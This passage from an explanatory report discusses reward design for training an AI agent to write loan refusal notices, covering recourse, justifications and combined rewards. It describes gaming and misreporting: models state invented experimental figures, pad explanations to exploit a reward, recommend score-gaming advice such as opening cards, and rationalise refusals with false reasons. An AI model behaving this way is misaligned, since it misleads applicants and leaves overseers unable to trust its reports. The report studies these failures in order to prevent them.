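Karvonen and colleagues then gave the reports to five simulators of different strengths. The reports helped the weak simulators predict the models' behaviour but made the strong ones worse at it. The trained models had learned to describe specific experiments confidently, and the results they described were often wrong. They were imitating examples that contained percentages from real experiments, but they wrote their own reports without running any.

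A notice in this style could do a lot of harm, because "Without your debt, we would have approved you in 90% of runs" sounds like a measurement and an applicant can't tell that it isn't one. The lender should let the agent state such figures only when a program has supplied them.

As in testing, a simulator exposes an omitted fact only if the altered inputs change that fact, so the lender should vary facts such as the applicant's neighbourhood during training. Training also favours wording that helps the simulator, and that wording may not help people.

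### Rewarding advice that works

The most direct reward for recourse uses the same procedure as the test for advice. A program makes the recommended changes to a copy of the file, reruns the decision and gives the agent a point if the result is an approval.

Researchers have trained systems with similar rewards, but these systems output new values for facts and don't write notices. *Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation* (2026) describes one that gets 10 points for reversing a classification, then loses points for each fact it changes and for the size of the changes. In their simulated competitions, Ceccon and colleagues rewarded a system when the people who had followed its advice got places. The system could score well by recommending changes so difficult that hardly anyone would complete them, since the few who did would nearly always get in. They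 therefore also rewarded the share of refused applicants who managed to follow the advice and reapply. Another part of the reward discouraged the system from setting much higher targets for some people than for others.

The nearest example with written explanations is *RewardExplainer* (2026). It trains a language model to explain why a *reward model*, which scores chatbot responses, prefers one response to another. To test an explanation, the method strengthens, weakens or removes the feature the explanation mentions, and uses the result as feedback for further training. This resembles following advice and rerunning a decision, but the decisions are about text, not people.

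A reward for notices whose advice works is therefore still only a design, and the invented loan shows how it could go wrong. The applicant earns $50,000, owes $10,000 and has one credit card. Suppose the lender rates the effort of each change from 0 to 1 and subtracts that rating from the reward for advice that works. Suppose also that opening cards would leave the applicant's chance of repaying the loan at 70%, while the other successful changes would raise it to at least 80%.

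| Advice | Score afterwards | Reward for approval | Minus effort | Minus effort, and zero if repayment is below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open two more cards | 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Repay $7,000 | 10.1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Increase income to $60,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Increase income to $100,000 | 18 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Repay $3,500 | 9.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding approval alone gives the agent no reason to avoid telling people to open cards, or to recommend a modest raise over an enormous one. Subtracting effort from the reward makes the modest raise score higher, but it also makes opening cards the highest-scoring advice, so training would push the agent to recommend it to everyone who could qualify that way. Only the reward in the last column includes improvement.

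The lender can't use its old records to estimate the chance of repayment in that column. In those records, people with three cards repaid more often, so opening two cards would appear to make the applicant much safer. The estimate has to come from a causal model or from following people who acted on earlier advice. Ceccon and colleagues review reinforcement-learning work that includes a 2025 method by Kanamori and colleagues, which rewards improvement as well as acceptance.

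A reward based on recourse validity would be easier to compute, because it needs only the facts that an explanation cites. But Arunkumar notes that citing more facts can never lower this measure. A notice that gave income, debt and number of cards as the reasons for every refusal would get the maximum score whenever recourse existed. Explanations can also pass without giving advice that works. When three small models had to say what the person should change, the advice succeeded as written in only 59% to 64% of the explanations that passed.

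Senthilkumar (2026), in *Procedure without Judgment*, reports a related problem from actual training. A small model, Qwen3-4B, had to explain a rule system's decisions without seeing the rules, and an exact program scored its answers. When the reward depended mostly on whether the cited facts were sufficient for the decision, the model padded its answers. The program made no mistakes, so Senthilkumar attributes the padding to the reward's design. Overall, reinforcement learning changed the model's strategy but not its accuracy.

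The lender can discourage padding by subtracting points for irrelevant facts and by scoring the exact changes that the notice recommends. It also has to reward the agent for correctly saying that no change within the person's control would help. Otherwise the agent will earn nothing on these cases whatever it writes, so training will not teach it to say that there is no recourse. The agent should get this reward only when an exact search has found no way for the person to qualify, or it could learn to give up on difficult cases.

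Rerunning the decision takes much more compute with a language model than with a formula. Suppose the lender trains on 15,000 applications, lets the agent make eight attempts at each notice, and reruns the decision 30 times to test each attempt. That requires 3.6 million decisions. Karvonen and colleagues used 30 runs for their test data but only ten for their training data. Using ten runs in this example would reduce the total to 1.2 million.

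### Rewarding justifications

To train an agent to justify refusals, the lender could base a reward on its written policy. A program would check that each rule the agent cites exists, was in force on the day of the refusal and applies to the facts in the file. This would catch invented rules, but the agent could still pass by citing a real rule that wasn't a reason for the refusal.

In a stricter design, experts write a reference argument for each decision, listing the grounds a complete justification would need, and the agent gets a point for each ground it includes. RGDT-Bench already contains such lists, although Zhao and colleagues built it to test models, not to train them. The agent could get full marks by reciting the entire policy, so it should also lose points for grounds that don't apply. The lender should not leave this scoring to a language model alone, because the evaluators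 that Zhao and colleagues tested were poor at detecting missing grounds.

Both designs could train an agent to rationalise. Sam's bank has a written policy on credit scores, and its experts could write a strong argument for a cut-off of 720. An agent that learned to explain Sam's refusal with this argument would score well, even though the bank approves white applicants with lower credit scores.

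The bank could reduce this risk by building the matched-case test into the reward, so that the agent loses points for every approved applicant who doesn't meet the standard it cites. The agent would then lose points for citing 720 in Sam's case. It should get the highest reward when it refers such a case to a person.

Another option is to ask people which notices they find convincing and train the agent to write more like those. The refused borrowers in Tominaga and colleagues' experiment rated false explanations as reasonable, so training on their ratings would have rewarded false reasons. Training for warmth also has risks, since the set of empathetic conversations used in *Introspective Coupling* makes models more inclined to agree with users. No experiment seems to have trained an agent on people's approval of its refusals and then checked whether its reasons are true.

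### What happened when researchers trained a mortgage agent

Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026), in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, come closest to training an agent for the whole task. They trained Qwen3-4B on American mortgage applications from 2024. The model reasons, writes an explanation and then decides. In one training stage, it got a point when its decision matched the lender's. In the next, it got points for writing to applicants in plain, polite language.

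With the prompt for applicants, supervised fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the agent's decisions from 63% to 72%, and rewarding the agent for matching the lender's decisions then raised it to 84%. The plain-language reward required text that a 13- or 14-year-old could read. The politeness reward reached its maximum when markers such as "thank you" and "please" made up a quarter of the text.

Prospective borrowers preferred the trained model's messages to the untrained model's in 78% of 536 comparisons. On a five-point scale, their ratings rose from 3.44 to 4.05 for how practical the next steps were, from 4.18 to 4.55 for fairness and from 3.74 to 4.14 for trustworthiness. But Cheng and colleagues did not test whether the stated reasons had affected the decision, or whether the recommended steps would have changed it.

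They expected the reward for decisions to improve the explanations too, because the model writes its explanation before it decides. That is plausible, but the reward depends only on the decision. A model could decide correctly in its reasoning and then write any explanation that leads to the same result. A decision can also match lenders' past decisions and still be wrong. Cheng and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and sex from the data, but an example application in their paper still lists the percentage of minority residents in the area.

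The politeness stage also appears to have changed the decisions. Cheng and colleagues froze the part of the model that had learned to decide, and they describe its performance as essentially unchanged because accuracy fell only from 84% to 82.5%. However, the model became much more likely to approve applications. If three quarters of the test applications were approvals, as in the full dataset, the reported figures imply that its approval rate rose from about 74% to 87%. The model refused about 41% of the applications that lenders had refused, down from about 70%. A friendlier explanation probably made approval more likely, because the model writes its explanation first and then uses it as input to the decision. This might please applicants, but some would get loans they couldn't repay. It would be safer to make the decision final before the agent starts writing.

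### Combining the rewards

The simplest way to combine rewards is to average them, but then a notice can make up for a false reason with a pleasant tone. Suppose the invented lender scores two notices on five points and gives each the same weight:

| | Notice with the true reason | Notice with a false reason |
|---|---|---|
| Facts match the file | 1 | 1 |
| Reasons pass the accuracy test | 1 | 0 |
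| Advice works | 1 | 1 |
| Easy to read | 0.4 | 1 |
| Polite | 0.3 | 1 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Training on the average would favour the false notice. The lender should instead treat the first three as hard constraints, so that a notice gets no reward if it fails any of them. A notice should also get no reward if it includes rules the agent has made up or advice that only games the score. Among the notices that pass, the lender can reward those that are easier to understand, help readers predict other decisions and recommend less burdensome changes. It should leave people's approval out of the reward, or limit it to questions about tone.

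Hard constraints can leave the agent with nothing to learn from. Cheng and colleagues' method compares each attempt with the average for the same application, so if all eight attempts get zero, none is better than average. The lender can avoid this by starting with supervised examples. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-5 to write 30,000 of them, and gave it one chance to correct itself when its decision disagreed with the record. A program may be a better source of examples when it can compute the reasons. Senthilkumar found that a small model learned more from the worked steps of an algorithm than from those of Claude Opus and Sonnet, even though the training set included only the Claude models' correct answers. The lender can also get good examples by rewriting failed attempts, as Hase and Potts did.

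None of these rewards can show by itself that training has worked, because the agent may have learned to exploit them. The lender should therefore keep some tests out of training:

| What to hold out | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| One kind of fact, such as the applicant's neighbourhood | The agent reports only the influences it learned about in training |
| One set of rules, such as those for a different loan | The agent has memorised reasons; Senthilkumar's small model did better only on the rules it had trained on |
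| Refusals with four or more reasons, and refusals with no recourse | Good results on easy cases hide failures on hard ones |
| A stronger simulator from another developer | The explanations help only the simulator used in training |
| A later version of the decision function | The advice works only until the next update |
| Human readers who predict decisions and say what they would do next | The notices are convincing but not useful |

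The lender should also compare decisions before and after training, including the approval rate for each group of applicants. Checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the change in the mortgage model. If the reward keeps rising but the held-out results don't improve, the lender should stop training and read the highest-scoring notices, where an exploit is most likely to be visible.
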